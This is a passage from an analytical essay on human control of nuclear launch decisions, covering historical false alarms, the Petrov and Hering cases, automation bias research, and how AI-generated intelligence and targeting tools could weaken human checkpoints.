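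Even so, the alert lasted 33 minutes. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference to close the incident, but this triggered further precautions. According to Hart and Goldwater, the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat. Three days later, NORAD recreated the conditions to find the fault. The false missile warnings recurred, and Strategic Air Command sent its crews to their aircraft again.

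The senators concluded that the human part of the system had worked. The officers did judge well, and every step they took was reversible. But people who were sure that an alarm was false still carried out procedures meant for a real one, so their instructions mattered as much as their beliefs. Strategic Air Command later changed those instructions so that, under most conditions, its duty officer had to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data before alerting the crews.

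The Soviet Union had similar incidents. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes a malfunction in the mid-1970s that sent about 30 command centers of the missile forces an automatic order to go on combat alert. Only one obeyed, and the others recognized the order as a mistake. In 1978 the commander of a radar site ran his computer in training mode to impress a visiting party official, without telling his superiors. A simulated Chinese attack reached every higher command center, including the General Staff's, and officers at the early-warning army's command center called off the alarm about seven minutes before the projected impact.

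### What Petrov judged and what he could decide

On the night of September 26, 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the center that operated the Soviet early-warning satellites. The computer reported a missile launch from the United States, then several more, and classified them as an attack. His crew checked the equipment and found no malfunction, but the satellite's visual image did not confirm the launches. Petrov told the command post above him that he considered the alarm false.

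According to Podvig, Petrov judged the alarm false because he thought a surprise attack was unlikely despite the tension of that year, expected a real one to involve far more missiles, and knew that the new satellite system was unreliable. He was right, and *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) suggests that high clouds near a missile base in Montana had reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensors.

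Petrov was judging whether an alarm was real, and he had no authority to launch anything. Three levels of command stood above him: the early-warning army, the Air Defense Forces and the General Staff. Podvig argues that even if all three had believed the alarm, it could have led at most to a "preliminary command," which required the approval of the country's leaders. That command would have made it physically possible to transmit a launch order, but Soviet procedure was then to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before giving the order. Podvig finds no evidence that the General Staff was considering action, and he thinks officers would probably have recognized the alarm as false without Petrov. The popular story that one man prevented a nuclear war is therefore exaggerated.

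Accounts differ on what Petrov did. Forden and colleagues write that he "took no action," although the General Staff may have been calling him for information. Messmer's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) says that he did not report an incoming attack. Podvig's 2025 paper and a Chatham House study say that he reported to his superiors that the alarm was false. The last two versions are compatible, but they differ from the first on whether he told his superiors his opinion.

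The sources also leave some doubt about whether Petrov could have stopped the alarm. The 2000 article says his center had to validate a warning before forwarding it, but that the computer may have sent this one to the General Staff automatically. According to the 2025 paper, automatic transmission is more likely. If that is correct, Petrov could add his judgment to an alarm the General Staff had already received, but he could not hold it back. Podvig worked on both papers, so the later one is probably the better guide, though he warns that Soviet records are fragmentary.

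Petrov was right, but Messmer writes that Petrov received an official reprimand for breaking protocol. Petrov believed that investigators had tried to blame him for flaws in equipment that the military had rushed into service.

### Advisers and the officers who pass on the order

In the American system, the officers who assess a warning can conclude that there is no attack, but the president's advisers have no comparable power over the decision to launch. In *The President and the Bomb, Part III*, Wellerstein (2017) tried to establish whether the defense secretary has to agree to a launch. A 1974 Pentagon directive put the secretary in the chain of command, but under Air Force doctrine from 2015, the order goes from the president through the chairman of the Joint Chiefs to the commanders and their forces.

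William Perry, defense secretary from 1994 to 1997, said in the Radiolab podcast episode *Nukes* (2017) that the president might not call the secretary at all, and could go ahead with a launch even if everyone in the room objected. Wellerstein took this as settling the matter.

The Washington Post's *Our Best Hope Against Nuclear War* (2017) suggests that a defense secretary could ask for a delay to gather intelligence, or argue that a strike would kill too many civilians to be legal. A secretary who then refused a lawful order could be fired. According to The Washington Post's *If Trump wants a nuclear attack against North Korea* (2017), senior military advisers can do little except carry out the order or resign. Officials have sometimes tried to add an informal safeguard. Richard Nixon's defense secretary, James Schlesinger, reportedly told commanders to consult him before acting on any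 unusual order from the president.

The officers who transmit the order take a greater personal risk. An article in Lawfare, a legal publication, considers whether an officer at the Pentagon's command center could face a court-martial and prison for refusing to send a launch order. It argues that the order itself would be lawful. Perry expected a chairman of the Joint Chiefs who disobeyed to face legal consequences.

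Air University's *Worried about POTUS Nuclear Weapons Authorization* argues more optimistically that senior officers would refuse an illegal order even if the president fired them one after another, and that news of the first firing would spread quickly and defuse the situation. This might happen if a president were planning a strike over several days, but there would be no time for a series of public firings in the few minutes available after a missile warning. The argument also depends on the order being plainly illegal. Wellerstein expects the military to find some way around an obviously deranged order, and worries more about one that is merely rash. An authenticated order during an apparent attack would look neither deranged nor illegal, even if the warning were false.

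### The launch crew and Major Hering's question

Under the two-person rule, no one may carry out a step toward launch alone. In a Minuteman launch center, two officers each decode the order, compare the results and turn their keys at the same moment. Their key turn sends what the Air Force calls a "launch vote" to the missiles, and a launch requires votes from two different crews. These rules prevent one officer from launching missiles alone, but a crew that refuses the order cannot stop a launch if enough other crews obey.

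The rule does not test whether an order is wise, and crews see only a coded message, not the evidence behind it. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, an Air Force rescue pilot training to be a launch officer, noticed that the elaborate checks he was learning about did not cover the president. After class he asked his instructor what safeguards existed at that level, and the instructor told him to put the question in writing.

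In his letter, which he read aloud for Radiolab, Hering wrote that he might one day have to launch weapons because of an "invalid, unlawful order." He said he would turn his key, but with "a conflict of conscience." The Air Force removed him from training about six days before graduation and told him he had no need to know the answer. He replied in an interview that he did need to know, "because I am a human being," according to Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011). He lost a promotion, his flight status and his security clearance. After about two years of appeals, the Air Force forced him to retire, and he became a truck driver.

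Hering and the Air Force never agreed on what he had asked for. General Russell Dougherty, who commanded Strategic Air Command, later wrote that every time Hering promised to turn his key, he attached a personal condition, such as whether he thought the order was legal. Hering told Radiolab that he had said no such thing and had only wanted to know that some check on the president existed. Their accounts differ on whether the Air Force removed an officer who wanted a veto or one who asked whether anybody else had one. Hering promises in the letter to turn the key, which supports his account on the main point, but he also announces a conflict of conscience, so he was not offering the certainty that the Air Force wanted.

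The Air Force wanted to be certain that launch crews would fire because deterrence fails if an adversary doubts that they will, according to Sonya McMullen, a launch officer from 1997 to 2001 who spoke to Radiolab.

A later case gave officers with doubts limited legal protection. Captain Larry Tilley told the Air Force in January 1981 that he had moral objections to using nuclear weapons offensively. He soon said he would carry out any valid order, but the Air Force disqualified him from missile duty and then discharged him. The US Claims Court (1989) ruled that the discharge broke the Air Force's own regulations, which required trainees to disclose their doubts and forbade punishing them for being disqualified as a result. But the court left the Air Force free to keep such people off launch crews, reasoning that missile duty did not allow "any wavering or hesitation." By the Air Force's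 count, 49 missile officers had left the service on similar grounds in fiscal years 1979 to 1985.

The Air Force thus prevents most refusals by screening out the officers most likely to question an order. That is defensible if someone higher up has already had the chance to question the order and the power to stop it. More than 40 years after Hering asked his question, Perry answered that nobody has that power.

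### How automation can weaken checkpoints

Automation can take away what discretion these officers have without changing the president's authority, most directly by removing a post. Perimeter, the Soviet backup system, used command missiles that could send launch orders straight to the silos, bypassing every level in between. The United States sought something similar in the 1970s. Blair told Wellerstein that Pentagon officials wanted their command center to be able to send orders directly to the firing crews, which made the commanders in between less critical. Both governments feared that an attack could cripple their command systems and prevent retaliation. Since the intermediate posts mainly relayed orders, bypassing them may have removed little judgment. Bypassing Petrov's center was more serious, because the people there could tell that the alarm was false.

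Automation can also leave one person supervising work that several people used to do. Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command proposed in 2025 that AI choose the fastest and most secure route for a launch message, because a human operator could not work it out. *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (Trevithick, 2025) quotes him as insisting on a human in the loop to make sure that the transmitted data "is exactly right." That operator would check the message's accuracy but have no say over its contents. On the same panel, Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara assured the public that there would always be a human in the loop, and identified that human as the president.

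Little public evidence shows that upgrades have reduced crew numbers. Titan crews had four members and Minuteman crews have two, but these are different weapons, so the comparison does not show that new equipment replaced anyone. Changes in tasks are better documented, and they have not all had the same effect. After the 1980 false alerts, Strategic Air Command gave its duty officer an extra comparison to make, and NORAD installed a display that let its staff see what they were sending to other posts.

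A third effect is that the work at each post takes less time. General Cotton said in 2024 that he would rather take "a couple of minutes" than a couple of hours to give a president options for carrying out an idea. He was talking about planning, and a president might welcome the speed. But during those hours a planner might notice that an option was badly conceived, or a lawyer might object to it. The change would improve human judgment only if the president or someone else spent the saved time thinking.

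Software can also give every command post the same wrong assessment. In June 1980, officers became suspicious partly because the screens at different posts disagreed. If one model had sent every post the same false missile tracks, the officers' agreement would have proved little, because they would all have been relying on the same error. A model trained on simulated attacks might also have made the tracks look like a real attack. The only remaining clue would have been the blank sensor readings, if the officers could still see them. Shanahan warns that errors could spread this way across connected systems when people do not oversee them closely enough.

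Better machines could also make officers less skeptical. Podvig thinks the poor reliability of Soviet equipment helped prevent disaster, because operators expected it to fail. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop worried that people who rely on automation lose skills they would need if it broke down.

### Why fewer checkpoints can be safer

A person who can stop a false order can also stop a real one. If an order has to pass through five posts in turn, and each has a 98 percent chance of handling it correctly, only about 90 percent of orders would get through. Nuclear forces guard against this with backup channels and multiple crews, but a planner could reasonably prefer fewer people in the chain. The mid-1970s Soviet incident looks reassuring because the alert order was a mistake. If the order had been genuine, ignoring it could have left most of the missile force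 unprepared.

People also create dangers. In 2008, three officers at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota fell asleep while they were supposed to be watching classified launch code devices. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the codes were out of date, so the lapse did not compromise security, but the Air Force discharged all three. Blair worked out how he could have fired at least 150 missiles without authorization while he was a launch officer, according to Slate. Software that checked every message could make such an act harder. It might also have prevented the error Blair described, in which Strategic Command retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one.

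Automated message handling could also give leaders more time. In Blair's timeline, officers take about two minutes to format and send the president's order. If software did this in seconds, the president could deliberate for almost two minutes longer and the missiles would still leave on schedule. The software would not replace anyone who judges whether the attack is real. Automation is therefore easier to justify after the president's decision, when people mostly check codes, than before it, when they assess the warning.

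But a slow order also leaves time to catch a mistake. In Blair's timeline, about four and a half minutes pass between the president's order and the first launch. In that time, warning officers might discover that the alarm was false, and the president could try to cancel the order. Faster transmission would shorten this last opportunity, and the missiles would leave sooner unless the president used the saved time to wait before giving the order.

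## How machine outputs can settle the decision

Extra minutes help a president only if she could use them to reach a different decision. A person has nominal control when they formally decide but have no real ability to decide otherwise. The president in the border-war example had little more than nominal control, since nothing she saw or heard gave her a reason to refuse. A leader who accepts sound advice from a machine may still have real control, depending on whether she would have had a realistic chance of noticing if the advice had been wrong.

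A machine's output can remove that chance by giving the leader a false picture, attaching a confident number to it, or fixing a first recommendation in everyone's mind. The leader may also have no time to check the output, or may not know that a machine produced it. Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current AI systems could trigger a nuclear war without malice. They expect AI to amplify people's cognitive blind spots, speed up escalation and flood leaders with information during a crisis.

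No public record shows a leader making a nuclear decision with the help of modern AI. The best evidence comes from three non-nuclear cases: an experiment with military cadets, an incident in which US forces nearly boarded a ship, and the selection of bombing targets in Gaza.

### How AI can reach a leader indirectly

The false picture can also come from outside nuclear systems. Shanahan worries about AI inside nuclear command, but he also describes three ways AI could affect nuclear decisions indirectly. First, intelligence sensors, conventional weapons and ordinary military networks may use AI, and their results can shape what nuclear decision-makers believe. Second, staff may use language models for work that seems unrelated to nuclear weapons. Third, future AI agents may act across several systems on their own initiative, which would make their effects harder to predict.

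Suppose an image-recognition model built for conventional targeting mistakes fuel trucks for mobile missile launchers. An analyst then has a language model summarize the week's activity, and the summary mentions launchers leaving their bases. A second analyst cites the summary in an assessment of the enemy's intentions. Under the old NORAD rules that Blair described, strategic intelligence like this could have counted as one of the two signs behind a high-confidence warning. This could happen even if everyone in the chain did their job, and a government could still truthfully say that its missile-warning system contains no AI.

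An adversary could also create the false picture deliberately. Shanahan's examples are a faked video of a leader making a statement in a crisis and disinformation tailored to manipulate the indicators that warning analysts watch.

He wants governments to map these influences before a crisis, from the most likely to the most dangerous, and show the results to senior leaders. A complete map seems out of reach, because by his count the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, not including the ordinary networks that feed into them. But a government could start with the sources that warning teams use for their confidence report and trace each one back a few steps.

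### The false report about a Chinese ship

Shanahan published his warning in September 2025. The following spring, during the war with Iran, an analyst's use of AI nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East, as CNN's Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes an incident that began when an analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons program. The analyst went back to AI to write up this answer in the usual format for intelligence reports, and the result circulated within the military. Aircraft were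 already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, found the error and halted the operation. One source called the report "entirely false" and said the episode "almost started a war."

CNN relied on four anonymous sources and could not establish what the ship was carrying. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, had no immediate comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The officials who discovered the error also remain unnamed, and Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, says it is not known exactly how they found it. A required check may have caught it, or someone may simply have been curious. A required check would be much more reassuring, because a military can count on it next time.

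The second use of AI, which put the chatbot's answer into the usual report format, may have done as much damage as the first. An officer who saw the original answer would have recognized it as a chatbot's and might have asked where the claim came from. Once it was in the usual format, commanders treated the report as accurate, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. The disclosure rule Shanahan proposed for nuclear assessments might have prompted someone to check this report sooner.

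The officials also had time, because preparing a boarding takes much longer than the few minutes a president would have after a missile warning, and a commander can recall aircraft.

CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before and that the military had no common guidelines for catching them, which suggests the incident was not a freak accident. Their accounts don't establish an error rate, because nobody has published how many AI-assisted reports were correct.

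### Confident numbers and first impressions

The aide in the border-war example gave the president a 97 percent probability of attack. The president would see the same figure whether engineers had tested the model on thousands of recorded launches or only on simulations. As with the single sensor in the earlier calculation, the rarity of real attacks is one reason to doubt the figure. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, add that an accuracy statistic describes many cases together. It cannot show that the model is right about the warning in front of the president.

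People can also become too confident in a judgment when the information behind it fits together. *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* (McDermott, 2026) lists this "illusion of validity" among four biases that affect leaders' decisions. Connected software could make it worse, for example when linked warning and targeting systems seem to confirm each other.

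Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first figure or suggestion one hears. An analyst who looked at the three plumes without help might put the chance of an attack at 20 percent. If she saw the model's 97 percent first, she might lower it to 70 and believe she had been skeptical. The numbers are invented, but someone can disagree with a machine in this way and still end up much closer to its estimate than to the one she would have made alone.

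People also tend to judge by the information in front of them and neglect what is missing. Amoroso and colleagues take this point from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and apply it to AI-generated target lists. The list is easy to see, but finding grounds to reject an item takes effort. In the border-war example, the president's screen showed the ranked strikes but not the possibility of a fuel fire. Like the layout of an option menu, this omission could influence her choice without removing any of her powers.

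More information may not solve the problem. A president with seven minutes cannot read everything that sensors and analysts produce, so the more they produce, the more the decision depends on the person or software that writes the summary. But software could also reduce the load. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* recommends decision-support systems that account for the limits of human cognition. A modest example would be a display that shows the main reason for doubt beside the probability.

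### Do military users follow wrong advice?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite available evidence against it. Direct evidence about soldiers is scarce, but *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a May 2025 test of automation bias in 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. It compares them with 702 members of the public from nine countries who took the same test in 2022. Everyone in the comparison was of similar age and had attended university.

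Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, they then received advice described as coming from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right. They measured automation bias only in the five easier rounds, where participants could confirm the correct answer by comparing the aircraft with a guide.

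| Result | West Point cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Trials in which participants switched to wrong AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Trials in which participants did not switch to correct AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The second and third rows differ because the second apparently covers all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right. The third covers only rounds with wrong advice and is adjusted for differences between the groups, such as practice scores and knowledge of AI. On either measure, the cadets made this mistake less than half as often as the public.

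An error rate of 8.3 percent means that the cadets followed wrong advice about one time in 12. If three officers made independent mistakes at that rate, all three would accept about one false warning in 1,750. But officers who look at the same display under the same pressure do not make independent mistakes, so a second or third person adds less protection than they would in this calculation.

Kahn and colleagues interpret the last row as algorithm aversion, or rejecting a machine's advice in favor of one's own judgment, and conclude that it was much more common than automation bias. Their figure for algorithm aversion is probably too high because, judging by the number of trials, it appears to include people whose first answer was already correct and who had no reason to switch. The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own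 answer.

Distrust can still be dangerous. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. A warning officer convinced that war had begun might dismiss a model's correct finding that the missile tracks were false.

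The cadets switched their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in testing (8.5 versus 4.6 percent). Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference. Kahn and colleagues see this pattern as well-calibrated trust, and giving more weight to a tested adviser is sensible. But in the experiment, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, because the researchers had randomized the two separately. An officer with the same habit would be vulnerable to a system whose testers had overstated its reliability.

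The experiment probably gives a favorable picture of how people would handle a nuclear warning. Participants had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice, which would tend to limit anchoring, but in a warning center the machine's output may come first. The experiment also did not test cases where people do nothing because a machine fails to raise an alarm. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varied. A warning model that had been right for years might therefore be the hardest to doubt when it was wrong.

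West Point training may explain the cadets' better results, but the study cannot prove it. The two groups took the test three years apart, only 45 percent of the cadets invited completed it, and the cadets were much better at the task to begin with. The study also does not show how a general or a president would behave. Still, it is evidence against the assumption that military users will accept whatever a machine outputs.

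### When faster analysis leaves less time

Amoroso and colleagues doubt that using AI to speed up early-warning analysis would give leaders more time to think, which is one of the main arguments for it. Someone has to check the output, and in their view this could take as much time as AI saves, or more. Checking is necessary because even a very accurate model can sometimes report an attack that is not happening, and a single such error could lead to nuclear war. The model may also make mistakes that no person would make, and it is opaque, so its reasons are hard to examine.

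If AI saves s minutes in detection and analysis, and checking its output takes v minutes, the leader gains s − v minutes. If checking takes longer than the time saved, the leader has less time than without AI.

In Blair's timeline, a satellite detects a launch at minute one and the warning teams report their confidence at minute four. Suppose a model produces the assessment in 30 seconds instead of three minutes, so s is 2.5. If the teams then spend four minutes calling the sensor sites and comparing the raw data, the president loses 1.5 minutes. The table compares this case with others, assuming that every other step takes as long as before and that the president must still decide by minute 17.

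| Arrangement (illustrative) | Minutes saved (s) | Minutes added by checking (v) | President's time to deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blair's timeline without the model | 0 | 0 | 7 minutes |
| Model, then a four-minute check | 2.5 | 4 | 5.5 minutes |
| Model, then a one-minute check | 2.5 | 1 | 8.5 minutes |
| Model, with a four-minute check while staff assemble the conference | 2.5 | 0 | 9.5 minutes |
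| Model without a check | 2.5 | 0 | 9.5 minutes |

This step takes only three minutes today, so a model could save at most three minutes on it, and any longer check that delayed the next step would leave the president worse off. The president has the same amount of time in the last two rows, so the length of deliberation is a poor measure of the quality of control. In the last row, the president has more time to think about a claim that nobody has tested.

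The optimistic case holds if checking is quick or delays nothing else. A model could show an analyst the few seconds of infrared footage behind its conclusion, so that she could recognize a fire at a glance. Checking could also happen during the phone calls that bring the president and advisers together. Staff would then sometimes disturb the president about an alarm that the check later dismissed, but that is much less serious than misleading the president. AI could also save time on work whose results are easy to confirm, such as connecting those calls.

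A supporter of AI could object that people's assessments need checking too, and that Blair's three minutes already include some of that work. Officers might reasonably spend less time checking a model if it made fewer mistakes than the current process. This objection is strong for systems with a long record of real cases, but there is no such record for a large nuclear attack. Officers would therefore have little basis for deciding how much checking they could safely skip.

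### When commanders create the time pressure

A missile's flight time limits the time available for a nuclear decision, but commanders can also create a shortage of time. Amoroso and colleagues illustrate this with reports from Gaza. According to investigations by +972 Magazine and Local Call in 2023 and 2024, Israeli forces used AI systems such as Gospel and Lavender to generate lists of potential bombing targets. Specialists in the targeting division then approved or rejected each target.

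Unnamed sources said that automation had raised output from 50 targets a year to 100 a day. One said that the work was "like a factory" and that "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate." Another said that reviewers often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender. They typically spent about 20 seconds on each of its targets before authorizing a bombing, mainly to check that the target was male. Lavender reportedly made errors in about 10 percent of cases.

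Citing later reporting by The Washington Post, Kahn and colleagues say that the early claim about operators having only seconds to decide was probably incorrect. They attribute the use of Lavender instead to the confidence levels that Israeli commanders were willing to accept. If reviewers had 20 seconds, their control was largely nominal. But if commanders deliberately accepted a high risk of error, people did exercise control by setting a threshold in advance, and the objection is to the threshold they chose.

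Incentives could have a similar effect in a nuclear warning center. Amoroso and colleagues note that an operator who overrides a system may take the blame personally if the override goes wrong, while one who accepts its advice can blame the machine. The 2011 US instruction on regional missile warning already treated a missed launch more severely than a false report. An officer who rejected a model's warning would therefore risk missing a launch, the more serious failure, and would have to explain why he had trusted his own judgment over the model's.

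### What AI adds to an old problem

Leaders have always depended on information that other people select and summarize, and some of it has always been wrong. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming program at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that "before AI, we always had bad intel officers." Such officers did not explain how uncertain their data was or question where it came from.

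The US strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, on the first day of the 2026 war supports this reply. It killed more than 150 people. Critics quickly suspected AI, but former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign blamed humans, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). Keating writes that the likely cause was outdated data in Maven, the military's AI-enabled command system. People can produce a false picture by failing to update a database.

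So the problem predates AI and would remain without it. But Schneider also thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing less of where the data came from. The ship incident fits this description. Before chatbots, a polished report with a clear conclusion was at least weak evidence that someone had spent hours with the sources. An analyst can now produce one without doing that work, so a commander can infer less from how a report looks.

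AI can also spread one mistake across many intelligence reports, just as a shared model could put the same false tracks on every command post's screen. Ten careless analysts working separately will probably make different errors, and a commander who compares their reports may notice the conflicts.

Software can catch some errors that tired people miss, including outdated data. According to Keating, Palantir, which makes the Maven software, responded to the Minab strike with upgrades meant to make the system recheck its underlying intelligence before recommending anything. That could help with an outdated database entry. It would help less if the model had misread a current image, because the same model might misread it again.

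## Why a human should decide

If software can catch errors that tired people miss, accuracy may not be a lasting reason to keep a person in a launch decision. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026) describes wide agreement that people should stay in the "kill chain" (the steps from finding a target to attacking it), but different views about why. The reasons matter because they call for people at different points in the process. For example, needing someone to examine radar data does not explain why a president should hold the codes.

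### Catching errors

People and machines tend to fail in different ways, so a person may notice a mistake that a machine would repeat. For this reason, Amoroso and colleagues want a person to act as a fail-safe. They cite research in which people look for inputs that fool AI systems but not humans. People can also use facts from outside the system, as officers did in 1960 when they considered where Khrushchev was.

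To catch the machine's mistakes, people need to be involved early in the process, with access to the sensor data. A reviewer who sees only the machine's conclusion has little chance of finding a mistake in it.

This reason for having a human decide also weakens as machines improve, because reviewers make mistakes too. Suppose a reviewer accepts 10 percent of false alarms and dismisses 10 percent of warnings of real attacks. In the earlier example, the single sensor gave a false alarm in 1 of 100,000 periods, and a real attack came in 1 of 1,000,000. With that sensor, the reviewer would stop about 91 false alarms for every real attack she dismissed. With a model that gave a false alarm only once in a billion periods, she would dismiss about 110 real attacks for every false alarm she stopped.

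Even then, keeping her would make sense if launching on a false alarm were more than 110 times worse than missing a warning, which could be true for a country whose submarines could still retaliate. But with an accurate enough machine, the reviewer would do more harm than good. Nobody can yet show that a warning model is that accurate, because the test would take thousands of years of quiet periods. Catching errors is therefore a strong reason for human review today, but better evidence of machines' accuracy could overturn it.

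### Moral agency and answerability

Someone could trust a machine's accuracy and still object to letting it order the deaths of millions. On this view, the decision needs someone who understands what those deaths mean and can act on that understanding. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* quotes a definition of moral agency as the capacity to make "contextual, evaluative judgments about 'right and wrong'" while remaining responsible for the choice.

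Leaders make only some of these judgments. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023) defines a moral decision as one that affects human values, and cites an analysis that lists 24 stages from going to war to carrying out an attack. The paper concludes that there is no single moral decision-maker. In a nuclear force, an engineer who sets an alarm threshold weighs false alarms against missed attacks, and a planner who wants to be more certain of destroying a base accepts more deaths nearby. Moral agency therefore requires people to make every choice that involves values, including the final order.

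In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Chris McGuire, a former US official who worked on nuclear and AI policy, insists that a human must make the initial decision to use nuclear weapons, because it would be their first use in war since 1945. Once a nuclear war has begun, he expects leaders to delegate decisions, possibly leaving some launches to AI. Pranay Vaddi, another former US official, suggests that a president might one day approve a single option and let autonomous systems attack its targets, though no US nuclear weapon works this way now. The first use has special political importance, but the moral objection also applies to later launches, since they may hit cities with just as many people.

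This reason would no longer hold if a machine were itself a moral agent. A more immediate objection is that a moral choice made in advance might be enough. A president who selects a response in peacetime has exercised moral judgment, but about an imagined attack rather than the actual one.

Moral agency is easy to confuse with answerability. A person is answerable for a decision if they can be asked to explain it and take the consequences. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) discusses the idea that people are morally responsible for an action only if they have "guidance control" over it. Roughly, this means the action comes from their own reasoning and would change if they saw good reason to act differently.

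The president in the border-war example was able to change her mind, but she was given no reason to. It would be unfair to blame her fully for believing the 97 percent figure. She might still be responsible for letting the air force rely on one model, if she knew it was doing so.

To be answerable for a launch decision, people need knowledge and power, but they don't have to take the last step. *Meaningful human command* (2023) proposes using directives given in advance to keep people responsible for autonomous weapons without constant direct control. A government could apply this idea to a nuclear force by naming an official to answer for an automated system. It could also abuse the idea by keeping someone at the end of the process mainly to take the blame.

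According to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, there are no agreed accountability mechanisms for the human-in-the-loop principle. After a large nuclear war, no court or electorate might be left to hold anyone accountable. Accountability probably does the most good before a war, when officials know they may have to defend a threshold they set or a purchase they made.

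### What the law requires

In December 1994, the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The Court replied in 1996 with an advisory opinion, which does not bind states. The International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996* (1996) gives the votes:

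| Finding | Vote |
|---|---|
| No international law specifically authorizes the threat or use of nuclear weapons | Unanimous |
| No international law comprehensively and universally prohibits it | 11–3 |
| Any threat or use must comply with the UN Charter's rules on force and self-defense | Unanimous |
| Any threat or use should also be compatible with the law of armed conflict | Unanimous |
| Threat or use would generally violate the law of armed conflict, but the Court could not decide about extreme self-defense | 7–7, with the Court's president breaking the tie |

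The Court used "extreme self-defense" to mean a situation in which a state's survival was at stake. Amoroso and colleagues go slightly too far in describing this as the only exception to illegality, because the Court left open whether nuclear use would be lawful even then. Three of the seven judges who voted against the finding had also rejected the claim that no universal prohibition exists, so the tied vote does not mean that seven judges thought nuclear use was lawful.

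Self-defense permits only force that is necessary to respond to an armed attack and proportional to it. In the full opinion, published by the National Security Archive, the Court accepted that proportionality might not rule out nuclear weapons in every case, but it told states to consider their "profound risks." Some governments had argued that escalation was so likely that no nuclear response could be proportional, and the Court declined to measure that risk. It also noted that no government defending limited nuclear strikes had specified when they would be justified or whether they would tend to escalate into all-out use. Even a proportional response would have to distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid causing combatants unnecessary suffering.

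Nobody asked the Court about automation, so the need for a human decider is an inference from these rules. Whether a nuclear response is necessary depends on whether the attack is real, who launched it, and whether anything less could stop it. Proportionality depends on what the response would destroy and achieve that day. Lawyers reviewing a plan in peacetime cannot know these facts, so people have to apply the rules at the time, both when officers assess the attack and when the leader chooses a response.

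An error in the assessment can undermine the legal case for the response. Amoroso and colleagues discuss "putative" self-defense, in which a state sincerely but wrongly believes it is under attack. They note that legal scholars have said little about it and that debate about whether such mistakes can justify force has focused mostly on cyberattacks.

One legal argument for a human decision is that the rules of necessity and proportionality require someone to weigh lives against military aims, and no agreed formula exists for doing so. If states agreed on one, the legal case for a human would be much weaker. The case would also change if every nuclear strike were unlawful, because no human judgment could then make one lawful, and the law would require only someone with the power to refuse. Some people also argue that only humans can apply these rules because they were written with humans in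 mind. This argument is weak by itself, since states could rewrite the rules and a machine might learn to apply them.

### Legitimacy

Citizens may be owed a decision by a leader they chose, even if a machine would decide better. A program that predicted every election correctly would still have no right to replace the vote. Likewise, accuracy does not give a warning system the right to commit a country to nuclear war. On this view, legitimacy requires the elected leader to make the final decision. Software could do all the work leading up to that decision, as long as the leader still had a real choice.

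This reason is weak in a dictatorship. It also does not apply to the people in the target country, who did not vote for the leader deciding whether to launch.

Delegation is a harder problem for democracies. Voters elect a president to use their judgment, so a president who approved automatic retaliation in advance could claim to be doing what voters had asked. That claim is more convincing if the president can still cancel the instruction and the attack closely resembles the one the president planned for. It is very weak if a new president inherits a predecessor's choices without reviewing them.

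### Do people hold back?

People may also hesitate when their instructions call for a launch. This would matter even if the alarm were real and the planned response seemed lawful, because a leader might still refuse to kill millions of people in return. Petrov is a poor example of this, because he thought the alarm was false. Hesitation can prevent a launch only if someone is able to stop it at the final order or afterward. Since the US Air Force has tried to keep hesitant officers off launch crews, much of this responsibility falls on the president.

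Survey experiments only partly support the idea that people are restrained. In the Iran experiment by Slovic and colleagues, most American participants rejected a nuclear strike, but as many as 40 percent chose one in a war their country would probably win without it.

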